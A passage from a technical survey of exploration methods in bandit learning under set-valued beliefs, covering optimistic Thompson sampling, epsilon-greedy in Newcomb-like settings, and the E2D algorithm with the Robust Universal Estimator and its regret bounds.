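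K-learning therefore performs better than Thompson sampling against an informed opponent, but it still relies on a prior that gives the truth a reasonable weight. The bound for Game UCB doesn't depend on a prior, and its proof holds for opponents who know the payoffs. A designer who has a set of priors and faces an informed opponent has a good reason to prefer Game UCB, even though K-learning did better in the experiments.

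### Taking the highest of several draws

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Thompson Sampling for No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games*, kept the random draws but made them optimistic. Their benchmark is the best fixed action in hindsight, so their agent also tries to exploit weak opponents. After each round, it sees the opponent's action and proceeds as follows:

1. For each of its own actions, draw several possible payoffs against the opponent's action from the posterior.
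2. Keep the highest draw for each action, limited to the range from 0 to 1.
3. Treat these imagined payoffs as if they were real, and pass them to an algorithm that learns from seeing the payoffs of all actions.

One such algorithm is Hedge, which gives exponentially more probability to actions with higher total payoffs. Another is regret matching, which plays each action with probability proportional to how much more that action would have earned than the agent did.

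The method can fail when it takes only one draw per action. Li and colleagues combined it with regret matching in a game where the agent gets 1 if the two players' actions match and slightly less if they don't, against an opponent who always plays the most damaging response. If the payoffs drawn for an untried action are too low, regret matching gives that action no probability, so the agent never sees its real payoff. With some fixed probability, the agent therefore plays the same action forever while the opponent keeps choosing the other one, and the regret grows in proportion to T.

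Taking the highest of several draws prevents this, provided that the highest draw falls below the true payoff with probability at most about 1/√T, or 1 per cent for 10,000 rounds. If the true payoff equals the posterior mean, seven draws from a Gaussian posterior are enough. If it is one standard deviation higher, the agent needs 27 draws, and if it is two higher, about 200. Increasing the number of draws therefore has the same effect as widening the margin in UCB.

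With enough draws, the regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for every sequence of opponent actions. The bound depends on how much the agent can learn from one payoff about the others. The analysis uses Gaussian priors, so a designer with a set of priors still has to choose one that isn't too narrow.

Li and colleagues also tested the method in games with 50 actions on each side, against an opponent who knew the payoffs and the agent's current mixed strategy. The method's average regret fell faster than that of the corresponding UCB methods. In smaller games where nature changed its behaviour every 50 rounds, optimistic sampling with Hedge averaged a reward of 1.55 per round, with negative rewards 2.5 per cent of the time. Exp3 averaged 1.24, with negative rewards 19.4 per cent of the time. In a simulated contest between a radar and a jammer that adapted to the radar's last ten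 actions, optimistic sampling with regret matching needed a quarter as many samples as UCB with regret matching to reduce average regret to 0.01.

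## Epsilon-exploration: random trials under ambiguity

Epsilon-exploration draws an arm instead of a hypothesis, so it avoids the problem that Thompson sampling has with set-valued beliefs. In each round, the agent does the following:

1. With probability ε, draw an arm uniformly at random from a list of permitted arms and play it.
2. Otherwise, play the greedy arm, which is the arm that currently looks best.
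3. Update the set of beliefs with the result.

With one estimate per arm, the designer mainly has to decide how ε should fall over time. With set-valued beliefs, the designer also has to choose a rule for which arm counts as greedy and decide which arms can be tried at random, since some may be clearly inferior or have an unacceptable worst case.

### How fast ε should fall

The version that is easiest to analyse is explore-then-commit, which puts all the trials at the beginning. The agent tries each of two arms N times and then plays the one with the higher average for the rest of the run. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) derives the regret for ordinary bandits. By Hoeffding's inequality, each average is almost certainly within √(2 ln T / N) of the arm's true mean. If the agent commits to the worse arm, that arm had the higher average, so the two means differ by at most twice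 this margin. Only one of the arms is inferior, so the trials themselves lose at most N. This gives

regret ≤ N + 2√(2 ln T / N) × T

More trials increase the first term and reduce the second. The two are of the same order when N is about T^(2/3) × (ln T)^(1/3), and the regret is then of that order too. Ignoring the logarithm, the regret after a million rounds is on the order of 10,000, compared with 1,000 for a method whose regret grows like √T. The rate is worse because the agent fixes N in advance, so it tries a very poor arm as often as one that is nearly the best.

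Epsilon-greedy achieves the same rate if ε falls like t^(−1/3), ignoring logarithms and the number of arms. The agent then makes on the order of t^(2/3) random trials by round t, as in explore-then-commit, but the bound holds in every round and the agent doesn't need to know the horizon.

An agent that knows the gap between the arms can do much better. In the fixed-mean reading of the running example, the gap is always 0.2. If the agent tries B 84 times and then commits, it picks the wrong arm with a probability of at most about 0.1 per cent, and its regret over 10,000 rounds is at most about 19. It can also use the falling schedule from Auer and colleagues, which *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives as ε = K/(d²t), where d is a lower bound on the gap. If d is just under 0.2, the agent explores at random for about 50 rounds and with probability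 50/t after that. If B is the worse arm, these random trials add about 31 to its regret over 10,000 rounds.

### Trials of an arm with a fixed mean

Suppose ε stays at 0.1, both arms are on the list, and the agent prefers A until a 1 per cent test rules out a mean of 0.3 for B. If B's mean is 0.7, the test needs about 17 trials of B. The agent tries B in one round out of 20, so it takes about 340 rounds to get those trials. It plays A in the other 323 and loses about 65. An optimistic agent would play B 17 times in a row and lose nothing.

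After the agent switches to B, its random trials of A add another 0.01 of regret per round, bringing the total to about 161 over 10,000 rounds. If ε falls like t^(−1/3) instead, the agent completes the 17 trials of B within about 110 rounds, and the total regret is about 85.

A maximin agent may need less evidence. If its priors give the mean 0.7 a weight between 0.2 and 0.8, it prefers B as soon as B has two more successes than failures. It may go back to A after some failures, but on average it loses only about 26 by playing A while it prefers A. The trials therefore solve the problem of the maximin agent that never explores on its own, at least for this set of priors. If the weight can be anything from 0 to 1, no trial changes B's lower expectation, and the agent keeps preferring A.

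The ordinary guarantee of consistency still holds for precise hypotheses if the agent keeps trying every arm. ε may fall to zero, but not so fast that the trials stop. With ε = 1/t, the agent expects only about five random trials of B in 10,000 rounds, but the number grows without limit. With ε = 1/t², it expects fewer than one, however long it plays. If the trials continue, and every prior gives the true means at least some fixed minimum weight, all the posteriors converge on the truth. Maximin, the Hurwicz rule and the other decision rules then eventually choose the same arm, unless there is a tie.

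This argument also assumes that rewards don't depend on how the agent chooses its arms and that no trial does irreversible harm. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) calls an environment value-stable if the best value is still achievable after any finite sequence of actions.

### Trials of an arm with a floor

In the floor reading, a maximin agent that combines H1 (a floor of 0.3 for B) and H2 (a floor of 0.7) into one set can never rule out H1, however well B pays. B's lower expectation stays at 0.3, so the random trials don't affect the greedy choice. If B pays 0.7, the agent still plays A in 95 per cent of rounds and loses 0.19 per round, or 1,900 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 2,000 for an agent that never tries B.

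The fault lies in the greedy rule. The following table gives the approximate regret over 10,000 rounds with ε = 0.1 for different rules, when B pays at a steady rate:

| Greedy arm | B pays 0.7 | B pays 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest lower expectation, with H1 and H2 in one set | 1,900 | 100 |
| Highest lower expectation, with priors that give 0.7 a weight of 0.2 to 0.8 | 125 | 100 |
| Highest average reward so far | 107 | 101 |
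| Best arm of the most promising hypothesis not yet ruled out | 100 | 111 |

With the optimistic rule in the last row, almost all the regret comes from the random trials. The agent already tests H2 by acting on it, so a designer who uses this rule can set ε to zero.

The rule in the third row ignores the set and compares B's average over all its plays with A's 0.5. While the agent prefers B, that average is at least 0.5, so the agent has lost nothing by playing B instead of A. While the agent prefers A, it plays B only in trials, and each trial loses at most 0.2 on average. The agent's regret against H1 is therefore little more than 100, even if nature knows which rounds are trials and tries to exploit the rule.

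The same reasoning works for any fixed number of arms. The average of the arm with the highest floor can't stay far below that floor, and the greedy arm's average is at least as high. The trials lose an amount of order εT, and errors in the averages add a loss of order √(T/ε), up to logarithms. With ε = T^(−1/3), both are of order T^(2/3), so the rate from the ordinary case also bounds maximin regret. As Kosoy and Pathak note, Exp3 achieves a rate of √T with finitely many arms, so epsilon-greedy's main advantage is its simplicity.

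### Trials that mislead the agent

Explore-then-commit fails in the floor reading. Suppose the agent tries B 84 times and then commits. Nature can make B yield 0.7 during the trials and 0.3 afterwards. The agent gains about 17 during the trials and loses about 1,983 afterwards. A longer trial period doesn't help, because the results show only what B yielded during the trials, and H1 allows that to change later.

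In Kosoy's setting, nature sees which arm the agent has picked. When an epsilon-greedy agent prefers A, every play of B is a random trial, so nature can recognise the trials without knowing their schedule or seeing the agent's coin. If the rewards drop after the agent has switched to B, it will notice if it keeps updating B's average, but not if it treats its trials as a finished experiment.

The environment can behave differently during trials than after them without being hostile. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that chooses each day at random between a careful and a more aggressive driving style. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day. The experiment may well favour careful driving, because the reduction in accidents outweighs the longer journeys.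 But once the cars are common and people know they always drive carefully, other drivers may cut them off or refuse to give way. Journeys then take much longer than in the experiment, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

### Which arms to try at random

The simplest list contains every arm. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) points out that, in ordinary bandits, this makes the agent keep exploring arms that a few trials would have been enough to reject. Suppose the running example had a third arm, C, whose average reward was always between 0.1 and 0.2. With ε = 0.1, the agent would play C at random about 333 times in 10,000 rounds and lose at least 100 in reward compared with playing A, even though it knew from the start that C was worse.

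A shorter list contains only arms that no other arm dominates. In ordinary bandits, this leads to the successive elimination algorithm, in which the agent plays the remaining arms in turn and drops an arm when its upper confidence bound falls below another arm's lower confidence bound. Because the results now determine how long each arm stays on the list, the regret falls from order T^(2/3) to order √(KT ln T).

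With set-valued beliefs, the designer can use the maximality rule, which removes C immediately because A is better under every distribution in the set. But in the floor reading it never removes B, because B could still yield 1 under H1 even after the data have ruled out H2. If the goal is low maximin regret, it makes more sense to list only arms that have the highest lower expectation under at least one remaining hypothesis. B then stays on the list until H2 is ruled out. After that, A is the best arm under H1, the only hypothesis left, and the trials of B can stop.

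The designer can also require an acceptable worst case. A trial of B loses at most 0.2 on average compared with A, so a designer willing to risk an expected loss of 50 over 10,000 rounds can allow 250 trials of B, which corresponds to ε = 0.05. Setting a minimum on each arm's lower expectation is cruder. If the minimum is 0.4, the agent never tries B and returns to playing A forever.

There may be no good setting of ε in the trap bandit of Aryal and colleagues, where the arm that pays more often may carry a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the agent prefers the other arm and ε is 0.1, it tries the trapped arm about five times in 100 rounds. In a risky world, these trials together lose 48 on average, but there is only about a 5 per cent chance that any of them sets off the trap, so the agent learns little. It would need about 300 trials without a catastrophe, or 6,000 rounds, to rule out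 the trap with 95 per cent confidence. In a risky world, 300 trials would lead to about three catastrophes.

### When others respond to the exploration rate

So far, the trials have affected the rewards only through which arms the agent plays. But if people or machines can predict the agent's policy (the probabilities with which it chooses its actions), the exploration rate itself affects the reward from every arm.

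Newcomb's problem is the standard example. In the version that Aryal and colleagues used, a transparent box holds 1 dollar, and an opaque box holds either 10 dollars or nothing. The agent takes either the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, a predictor fills the opaque box if it predicts one-boxing. A perfect predictor in this version knows the agent's policy but not the outcome of its random draw, so if the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor also predicts one-boxing with probability p. The opaque box is therefore worth 10p on average, and the agent gets the extra dollar with probability 1 − p:

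expected reward = 10p + (1 − p) = 1 + 9p

The best policy is to one-box every time, for a reward of 10. If the agent prefers one-boxing but explores uniformly with probability ε, it one-boxes with probability p = 1 − ε/2 and loses 4.5ε per round, or 0.45 when ε = 0.1.

The agent can't detect this loss by comparing the two actions. The predictor has already acted, so two-boxing yields 1 more than one-boxing for the same box contents. With ε = 0.1, the agent's average recorded reward is about 10.5 for two-boxing and 9.5 for one-boxing. The random trials therefore look profitable, even though they make the opaque box empty more often in all rounds. An epsilon-greedy agent will switch to two-boxing, which reduces p to 0.05 and its average reward to 1.45. From then on, exploration raises the reward, because the predictor fills the box only because the agent sometimes explores.

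For a predictor with accuracy α between 0.5 and 1, the formula used by Aryal and colleagues gives

expected reward = 11 − 10α + (20α − 11) × p

When the predictor's accuracy is 0.9, exploration lowers the expected payoff of an agent that prefers one-boxing by 3.5ε per round. At 0.55 it has no effect on the expected payoff, and below that two-boxing is the better policy. In the simulations, the infra-Bayesian agent consistently chose the best policy, but it already knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The experiment shows the benefit of evaluating whole policies, but it doesn't test any method of exploration.

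The agent here needs hypotheses that specify what each policy leads to, not just a credal set for each arm. One-boxing pays 0 or 10, and two-boxing pays 1 or 11, so a maximin agent that considers each arm separately picks two-boxing, which guarantees 1. It needs the hypotheses about policies to find that one-boxing can guarantee 10.

Bell and colleagues studied how ordinary value-based agents behave in such environments. These agents learn an estimated value for each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues proved that if such an agent's estimates become accurate and its policy converges, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it uses is the best action given that others expect this policy.

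In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing isn't ratifiable, because an agent that others expect to one-box would get more by taking both boxes. The only ratifiable policy is to two-box every time. In the version Bell and colleagues used, this earns 5 per round, compared with 10 for one-boxing. An agent that keeps exploring can therefore converge only to the worse policy. Their result for agents that stop exploring is weaker and doesn't rule out one-boxing. If such an agent settles on one-boxing and never tries two-boxing again, it never finds out that two-boxing would earn more in a single round.

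In other environments, epsilon-greedy can't converge at all. In a problem called Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between two cities, and Death goes to the one where he expects to find the agent. The agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and nothing otherwise. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best, is to choose each city with probability 0.5, earning 5 on average. Epsilon-greedy always favours one city. With ε = 0.1, it goes there 95 per cent of the time and earns only 0.95 on average. Its estimate for that city then drops, so it switches to the other city, where the same thing happens.

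Some value-based agents do better here. A softmax agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(estimated value / temperature), so it can learn to mix its actions. Bell and colleagues tested one in a variant in which the agent gets 5 instead of nothing if it meets Death in Aleppo. The best policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, and the agent reliably learned this policy if its temperature fell slowly enough. But they also constructed a problem with three actions in which softmax agents can't converge either. Epsilon-greedy agents kept switching between the three actions at longer and longer intervals in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss counts ten times as much as a win and the opponent copied the agent's probabilities.

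These failures depend on how the predictor works. Bell and colleagues point out that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor predicts the action itself with some fixed accuracy. If it also foresees the random trials, the box is usually empty when the agent tries two-boxing. The agent then records higher payoffs from one-boxing, and ordinary epsilon-greedy learns to one-box.

If others respond to the policy, the agent can treat whole policies as arms. In Newcomb's problem, it could one-box for a block of rounds and then two-box for another block, each long enough for the predictor to adjust. It would see that the first policy earns 10 per round and the second earns 1. Drawing a new policy every round wouldn't work, because the predictor would respond to the overall probability of one-boxing. The list of policies must include mixtures, or the agent will miss the best policy in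 Death in Damascus.

### Detecting wasted exploration

The earlier test for immovable priors, which runs the update on artificial rewards, can also show before the agent plays whether its random trials will be useless. If B gives a reward in all 500 artificial trials and the agent still prefers A, no real trial will change that preference. The designer should then change the set or the greedy rule, since a larger ε would only add useless trials.

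During the run, the designer can check whether each batch of trials either taught the agent something or paid enough to be worthwhile anyway. Kosoy and Pathak's learner works on this principle. It chooses an arm optimistically and plays it for a block of n rounds. They call the block informative if its results make the learner enlarge its set of possible average outcomes. An informative block may lose an amount of order n, but the number of these blocks grows only like ln n. In an uninformative block, the average reward falls short of the maximin value by at most about 1/√n. Ignoring factors that don't depend on n or T,

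regret ≤ n × ln n + T / √n

With n = T^(2/3), the regret is of order T^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors, the same rate as for explore-then-commit. In both cases, the regret is this high because the learner finishes each block even if the first few results are already far outside the set. If the learner instead checks the average after every round and ends the block once the evidence is strong enough, the regret falls to order √T.

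Random trials have no such guarantee, but the designer can check them in the same way. If a batch of trials of B yields less reward than A and leaves the set unchanged, the agent has lost reward for no benefit. If B keeps yielding more than A and the agent still prefers A, the agent is ignoring useful evidence when it chooses greedily. The designer can also compare an arm's average reward in random trials with its average as the greedy choice. If B averages 0.7 in random trials but 0.4 when the agent prefers it, the trials are a poor guide to B's reward as the greedy choice.

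The designer can test whether others respond to the exploration rate by varying ε and looking only at the rounds in which the agent plays its greedy arm. In an ordinary bandit, the average reward in these rounds doesn't depend on ε. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, one-boxing earns an average reward of 9.5 when ε is 0.1 and 9.9 when it is 0.02. A few hundred rounds at each rate are enough to detect the difference if the predictor adjusts quickly to the new rate.

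## Computing exploration probabilities from estimates

An agent can compute in every round how often to play each arm, based on its current predictions and on which hypotheses it might be confusing with one another. With a fixed exploration rate, the designer finds out only afterwards whether the random trials were worthwhile. Foster and co-workers introduced this approach of computing the probabilities in 2021 for precise hypotheses, and Appel and Kosoy extended it to set-valued hypotheses, for which it is the most general known method. Unlike Kosoy's analysis of IUCB, theirs does not require hypotheses to consist of linear equations, so it covers floors such as H1 and H2.

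In each round, the agent predicts what every arm would yield. It then looks for a distribution over arms that keeps regret low under every hypothesis it can't yet distinguish from its prediction. If a hypothesis implies that the agent could earn much more than it expects to, the agent has to put enough probability on the arms where the hypothesis and the prediction differ to find out which is wrong.

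### How far a prediction is from a hypothesis

The Hellinger distance measures how easily data can separate two distributions. For distributions P and Q over a finite list of outcomes, its square is

squared distance = 1 − sum over outcomes of √(P(outcome) × Q(outcome))

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. For two arms that pay with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, the sum is 2√0.21, or about 0.9165, so the squared distance is 0.0835. For n independent plays, the sum is the one-play sum raised to the power n. After 50 plays it is about 0.013, so the squared distance between the two full records is 0.987 and the arms are hard to confuse.

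Appel and Kosoy's one-sided distance from a single predicted distribution to a hypothesis is the distance to the nearest distribution that the hypothesis allows. If the agent predicts that B pays with probability 0.7, the distance is 0 to both H1 (a floor of 0.3) and H2 (a floor of 0.7). If it predicts 0.3, the distance to H1 is still 0, but the squared distance to H2 is 0.0835. The agent could also predict a set, but Appel and Kosoy prove that the worst case for their method is always a precise prediction.

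### The decision-estimation coefficient

The decision-estimation coefficient measures how much regret per round the agent must risk, given its prediction. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023) defines one version with a tolerance ε². (This ε is not the exploration rate in epsilon-greedy.) This version includes only hypotheses whose expected squared distance from the prediction, given the agent's probabilities of playing each arm, is at most ε². The agent picks the probabilities that minimize its largest regret under these hypotheses.

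Appel and Kosoy soften the cutoff. In their fuzzy coefficient, an opponent spreads a total weight of at most 1 over the hypotheses:

coefficient = minimum over the agent's probabilities, of the maximum over the opponent's weights, of the weighted sum of (maximin value of the hypothesis − predicted reward)

The weighted sum of the expected squared distances must be at most ε², so a hypothesis with an expected squared distance of 2ε² can still have a weight of one half.

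The running example is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the agent predicts 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, and plays B with probability p.

1. The predicted reward is 0.5 − 0.2p. This falls short of H1's maximin value by 0.2p, and of H2's by 0.2 + 0.2p.
2. The prediction fits H1 exactly. It conflicts with H2 only on arm B, so the expected squared distance to H2 is 0.0835p.
3. The opponent can therefore give H2 a weight of at most ε²/(0.0835p), and it gives the rest to H1. The weighted shortfall is 0.2p + 0.2ε²/(0.0835p).
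4. This is smallest when the two terms are equal, at p = ε/√0.0835, or about 3.5ε. The coefficient is then 0.4p, or about 1.4ε.

The first term is the price of trying B if the prediction is right. The second is the price of ignoring B if H2 is right, and it falls as the agent tries B more often. For 10,000 rounds and the estimator described below, ε² is about 0.00106. The same calculation for other predictions gives:

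| Predicted reward of B | Squared distance to H2 | Probability of playing B | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0835 | 0.11 | 0.045 |
| 0.4 | 0.0466 | 0.21 | 0.043 |
| 0.5 | 0.0211 | 1 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 | 0.0055 | 1 | 0.019 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When the prediction is 0.5, the two arms look equally good, but only playing B can show whether H2 is true, so the agent always plays B.

A hard cutoff would be dangerous here. With a prediction of 0.3, the agent could play B with probability just over 0.0127. The expected squared distance to H2 would then be slightly above ε², so the cutoff would exclude H2 and the coefficient would be only 0.0025. But if H2 were true, the agent would lose almost 0.2 per round, and the estimator's guarantee would allow the error to last for nearly all 10,000 rounds. For precise hypotheses, Foster and colleagues avoid such problems with a more elaborate algorithm.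 Appel and Kosoy found that it did not carry over well to sets, because they could not prove a regret bound for hypotheses just beyond the cutoff.

### The E2D loop

E2D, short for Estimations to Decisions, repeats the calculation in every round. Before it starts, the designer chooses an estimator and a limit β on the total error that the estimator should make about a true hypothesis. The tolerance ε² is β/T. The agent then does the following:

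1. Get a prediction for every arm from the estimator.
2. Find the probabilities that achieve the coefficient, counting only the hypotheses in the confidence set.
3. Draw an arm with these probabilities, play it and pass the outcome to the estimator.
4. For each hypothesis, add the expected squared distance from the prediction to a running total. Drop the hypothesis if its total exceeds β.

The agent compares each hypothesis with the estimator's predictions, never directly with the outcomes. It relies on those predictions staying close to every true hypothesis, so a hypothesis that stays far from them must be false.

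Suppose the prediction for B is always 0.3. The agent plays B in about 11 per cent of rounds, and each round adds 0.0094 to H2's total. With β at 10.6, the agent drops H2 after about 1,130 rounds. By then it has played B about 127 times, at a total loss of 25. From then on it plays only A, so exploration ends without a schedule for reducing it.

### Why accuracy is not enough

An accurate prediction of an arm's outcomes is also an accurate prediction of its reward when hypotheses are precise, but not necessarily when they are sets. Appel and Kosoy give the example of an arm whose reward is at least 0.7 according to a true hypothesis. The reward is 0.8 in every round, but the agent keeps predicting 0.9. The hypothesis allows 0.9, so the distance is 0 and the prediction counts as perfectly accurate, even though the agent overestimates the reward by 0.1.

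This can lead to linear regret. Suppose the agent knows that another arm always gives a reward of 0.85. The agent still prefers the arm with the inflated prediction, so it loses 0.05 per round, or 500 over 10,000 rounds, and never observes anything that conflicts with the hypothesis.

An estimator therefore needs a second guarantee, a limit α on the total amount by which it overestimates the rewards of the arms the agent plays. Averaging past outcomes doesn't provide such a limit. If B gives a reward of 0.9 for 5,000 plays and 0.7 for the next 5,000, the running average is too high throughout the second half, by a total of about 690. That total grows in proportion to the number of plays.

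### The Robust Universal Estimator

Appel and Kosoy's Robust Universal Estimator (RUE) gets its predictions from an imaginary betting market. Every hypothesis has a bettor, who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions are far from it. A pessimistic bettor makes money if the predictions overestimate the rewards. Another bettor, with a tiny amount of money, bets on the uniform distribution, which keeps every outcome's probability above 0.

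After each outcome, the estimator multiplies the wealth of a hypothesis's bettor by

√(probability of the outcome under the nearest allowed distribution / probability under the market's prediction) + squared distance

Suppose the market predicts 0.5 for B. The nearest distribution that H2 allows is 0.7, so the wealth of H2's bettor is multiplied by 1.20 after a success and by 0.80 after a failure. On average, the bettor breaks even if B succeeds half the time and gains 8 per cent per play if B succeeds 70 per cent of the time. H1 allows 0.5, so its bettor has no reason to bet and its wealth stays the same.

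The pessimist's wealth is multiplied by

1 + √(ln 2 / T) × (predicted reward − actual reward)

The estimator sets each prediction so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome. To find that prediction, it minimises a sum over the bettors. Each hypothesis's bettor contributes their wealth times twice the squared distance to the hypothesis, and the pessimist contributes their wealth times √(ln 2 / T) times the predicted reward. (The uniform bettor counts as a bettor for a hypothesis that allows only the uniform distribution.)

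Since the total never changes, nobody can get richer than the whole market. The bettor for a true hypothesis starts with a share of 1/(2N), where N is the number of hypotheses, and would eventually own more than everything if the predictions stayed far from that hypothesis. So they can't stay far from it. Appel and Kosoy turn this into a bound on the total squared distance, which holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

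β = ln(2N/δ)

With two hypotheses and δ = 1/10,000, this is the 10.6 used above. It is close to the corresponding bound for ordinary Bayesian updating.

The pessimist starts with half the wealth, so they can at most double it. Over a horizon of 10,000 rounds, predictions that are 0.1 too high would double it in roughly 830 plays, so such an error can't last much longer. Allowing for luck, the bound on overestimation is

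α = √T × (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ)))

or about 600 in the example.

The market also solves the problem that likelihoods had with nested hypotheses. Suppose the agent leaves A out of the market because it already knows that A pays 0.5. The bettors for H1 and H2 each start with a quarter of the wealth, and the first prediction for B is about 0.693. H1 allows that value, so its bettor doesn't bet against it. H2 requires at least 0.7, so its bettor pushes the prediction up, while the pessimist pulls it down slightly. H2 can therefore set the prediction without having to outperform H1, and the agent starts by playing B, as an optimistic agent would.

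If B in fact pays 0.3, money flows from H2's bettor to the pessimist, and the prediction falls to 0.5 after about 125 plays. The agent then plays B less and less often until it drops H2, after about 260 plays of B and a loss of about 50. The simple test with an error rate of 1/T² lost at most 12.5, so the more general method loses more in a problem this small.

When there are infinitely many hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy choose a finite grid and enlarge the set at each grid point until it contains all the neighbouring hypotheses. At least one enlarged hypothesis is then true, even if the true one lies between grid points. The method relies on hypotheses being sets, because a precise hypothesis at a grid point would be wrong if the true one lay between points. With a finite list of outcomes, the estimation error β then grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis class times the logarithm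 of T.

### The regret bound

For rewards between 0 and 1, Appel and Kosoy prove that for every hypothesis in the class,

maximin regret ≤ 2T × coefficient + α + 2Tδ

where the coefficient is the largest for any prediction. The proof splits the regret in each round into two parts. The agent may earn less than it predicted, and α limits the sum of these losses. The predicted reward may also be lower than the true hypothesis promises. If the true hypothesis is within the tolerance, this shortfall is at most the coefficient. If it is k times too far away, the opponent could still have given it a weight of 1/k, so the shortfall is at most k times the coefficient. The total distance is at most β = Tε², so these values of k can add up to at most T. The two cases together give 2T times the coefficient. The last term covers the small chance that one of the estimator's guarantees fails.

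In the example, the bound after 10,000 rounds is about 901 + 596 + 2, or 1,500, which is three-quarters of the 2,000 that the agent could lose by always playing the wrong arm. After a million rounds, the bound is about 17,700, or 0.018 per round.

If only H1 remains and B's predicted reward is above 0.5, both arms meet the benchmark. The coefficient is then 0 for every choice of probabilities, so E2D does not determine which arm to choose. A designer who wants the extra reward can break ties in favour of the arm with the higher predicted reward.

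For precise hypotheses, E2D recovers known regret rates. According to *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026), its regret is at most of order √(KT ln N) with K arms and N possible reward functions. With infinitely many arms whose rewards depend linearly on d features, d replaces K in this bound.

### Which hypothesis classes an agent can learn

Appel and Kosoy call a class learnable if some algorithm's regret grows no faster than a fixed power of T below 1, whichever hypothesis is true. E2D achieves this if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and estimation is easy enough that α and β grow no faster than some power of T below 1. They also prove that no algorithm can achieve it if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε.

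It does not determine the exact rate. Ignoring logarithms and estimation errors, the bounds compare as follows:

| Coefficient shrinks like | Regret of E2D is at most of order | Regret of any algorithm is at least of order |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | No bound from this theorem |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

The lower bound is weaker because its proof uses a smaller tolerance than the upper bound, and the coefficient shrinks with the tolerance. For precise hypotheses, Foster and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds that nearly match. The remaining gap comes from estimation, with a tolerance of about √(ln N / T) for N hypotheses in the upper bound and only about √(1/T) in the lower bound. For sets, nobody has shown whether E2D incurs more regret than necessary or the lower bound is too low.

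In the earlier game with a secret direction in D dimensions, regret grows at least like T^((D − 3)/(D − 1)). If estimation errors are small, the coefficient therefore can't shrink faster than about ε^(4/(D − 1)) as the tolerance parameter ε decreases. In 50 dimensions, ε would have to become about a trillion times smaller to make the coefficient ten times smaller.

### A better bound for linear robust bandits

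Appel and Kosoy also applied E2D to linear robust bandits, the problem that Kosoy designed IUCB for. They assume finite but possibly very large lists of arms and outcomes. With R, S and W as in IUCB's bound, and Z for the dimension of the parameter space, the coefficient is at most

16 × (1/S + 1) × R × √(WZ) × ε × ln(1/ε)

The estimation error β grows in proportion to Z, so ε contributes another factor of √Z. The regret is therefore at most of order

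Z × (1/S + 1) × R × √(WT)

up to logarithms. IUCB's bound has Z² in place of Z. The new dependence on the dimension matches the lower bound for ordinary linear bandits, up to logarithms.

The constants are still impractically large. For the doctor who adjusts a patient's doses, with R at its upper limit of 12, the bound on the coefficient stays above 1, the largest possible regret per round, until ε falls below about 0.00004, which takes billions of rounds.

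### What E2D costs to compute

With short lists of arms and hypotheses, E2D is easy to run. Appel and Kosoy show that the agent can replace the tolerance with a price γ on information. It then chooses its probabilities to minimise the largest value, over all hypotheses, of

maximin value − predicted reward − γ × expected squared distance

For a fixed γ this is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly, so the agent only has to search for the best γ. RUE's predictions are also solutions to convex problems.

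RUE is hard to compute because it needs a bettor for each hypothesis, and a grid with 100 values for each of ten parameters has 10²⁰ hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy do not consider how much computation this takes.

E2D's probabilities can be hard to compute even with precise hypotheses. Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation*, study agents that see a signal instead of their loss. One example is a service that answers questions with a cheap language model or an expensive one, and finds out whether the cheap answer was right only if it pays for the expensive one. The agent's side of the E2D problem is simple, but finding the worst hypothesis is not a concave maximisation, so a search may stop at one that is not the worst.

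The agent doesn't need the exact solution, however, because the regret bound holds for any probabilities that make the worst case small enough. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that two rules that need little computation produce such probabilities. If the agent may have to play some third action to learn which of two others is better, a form of epsilon-greedy gives the optimal regret rate of T^(2/3). If playing the two actions is enough, the agent can get the optimal rate of √T with inverse gap weighting, which plays an action less often the further it seems to be behind the best one.

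E2D's solution for the running example follows a similar pattern. When B's predicted reward rises from 0.3 to 0.4, its gap to A halves and the probability of playing it nearly doubles, from 0.11 to 0.21. This suggests a rule that takes little computation might also work for sets. But the proofs by Balagopalan and colleagues require a single true outcome distribution for each situation, so they don't cover the case where nature can choose a new one every time.

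### Which robust bandits have efficient learners

In *linear infra bayesian bandits*, a post about her thesis, Kosoy says that nobody had an efficient algorithm for the robust version of linear bandits, probably just because nobody had got around to finding one. Kosoy and Pathak have since found one for an important special case and proved that several closely related cases are intractable.

They call a learner efficient if its running time is polynomial in T and the size of the problem description, and its regret is at most a polynomial in that size times T raised to a fixed power below 1. Requiring only that regret grow more slowly than T would be too lenient, because a learner could then postpone an enormous computation until it was small relative to the number of rounds played.

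In the tractable case, both the arms and the outcomes form balls in ordinary space, and the reward is linear. Each hypothesis is a set of equations

C × expected outcome + B × arm + d = 0

with unknown coefficients B, C and d. (B is a matrix here, not the arm.) The arm can shift the expected outcomes that nature may choose, but it can't change the coefficients C that multiply them. The generalised sine S must also stay away from 0.

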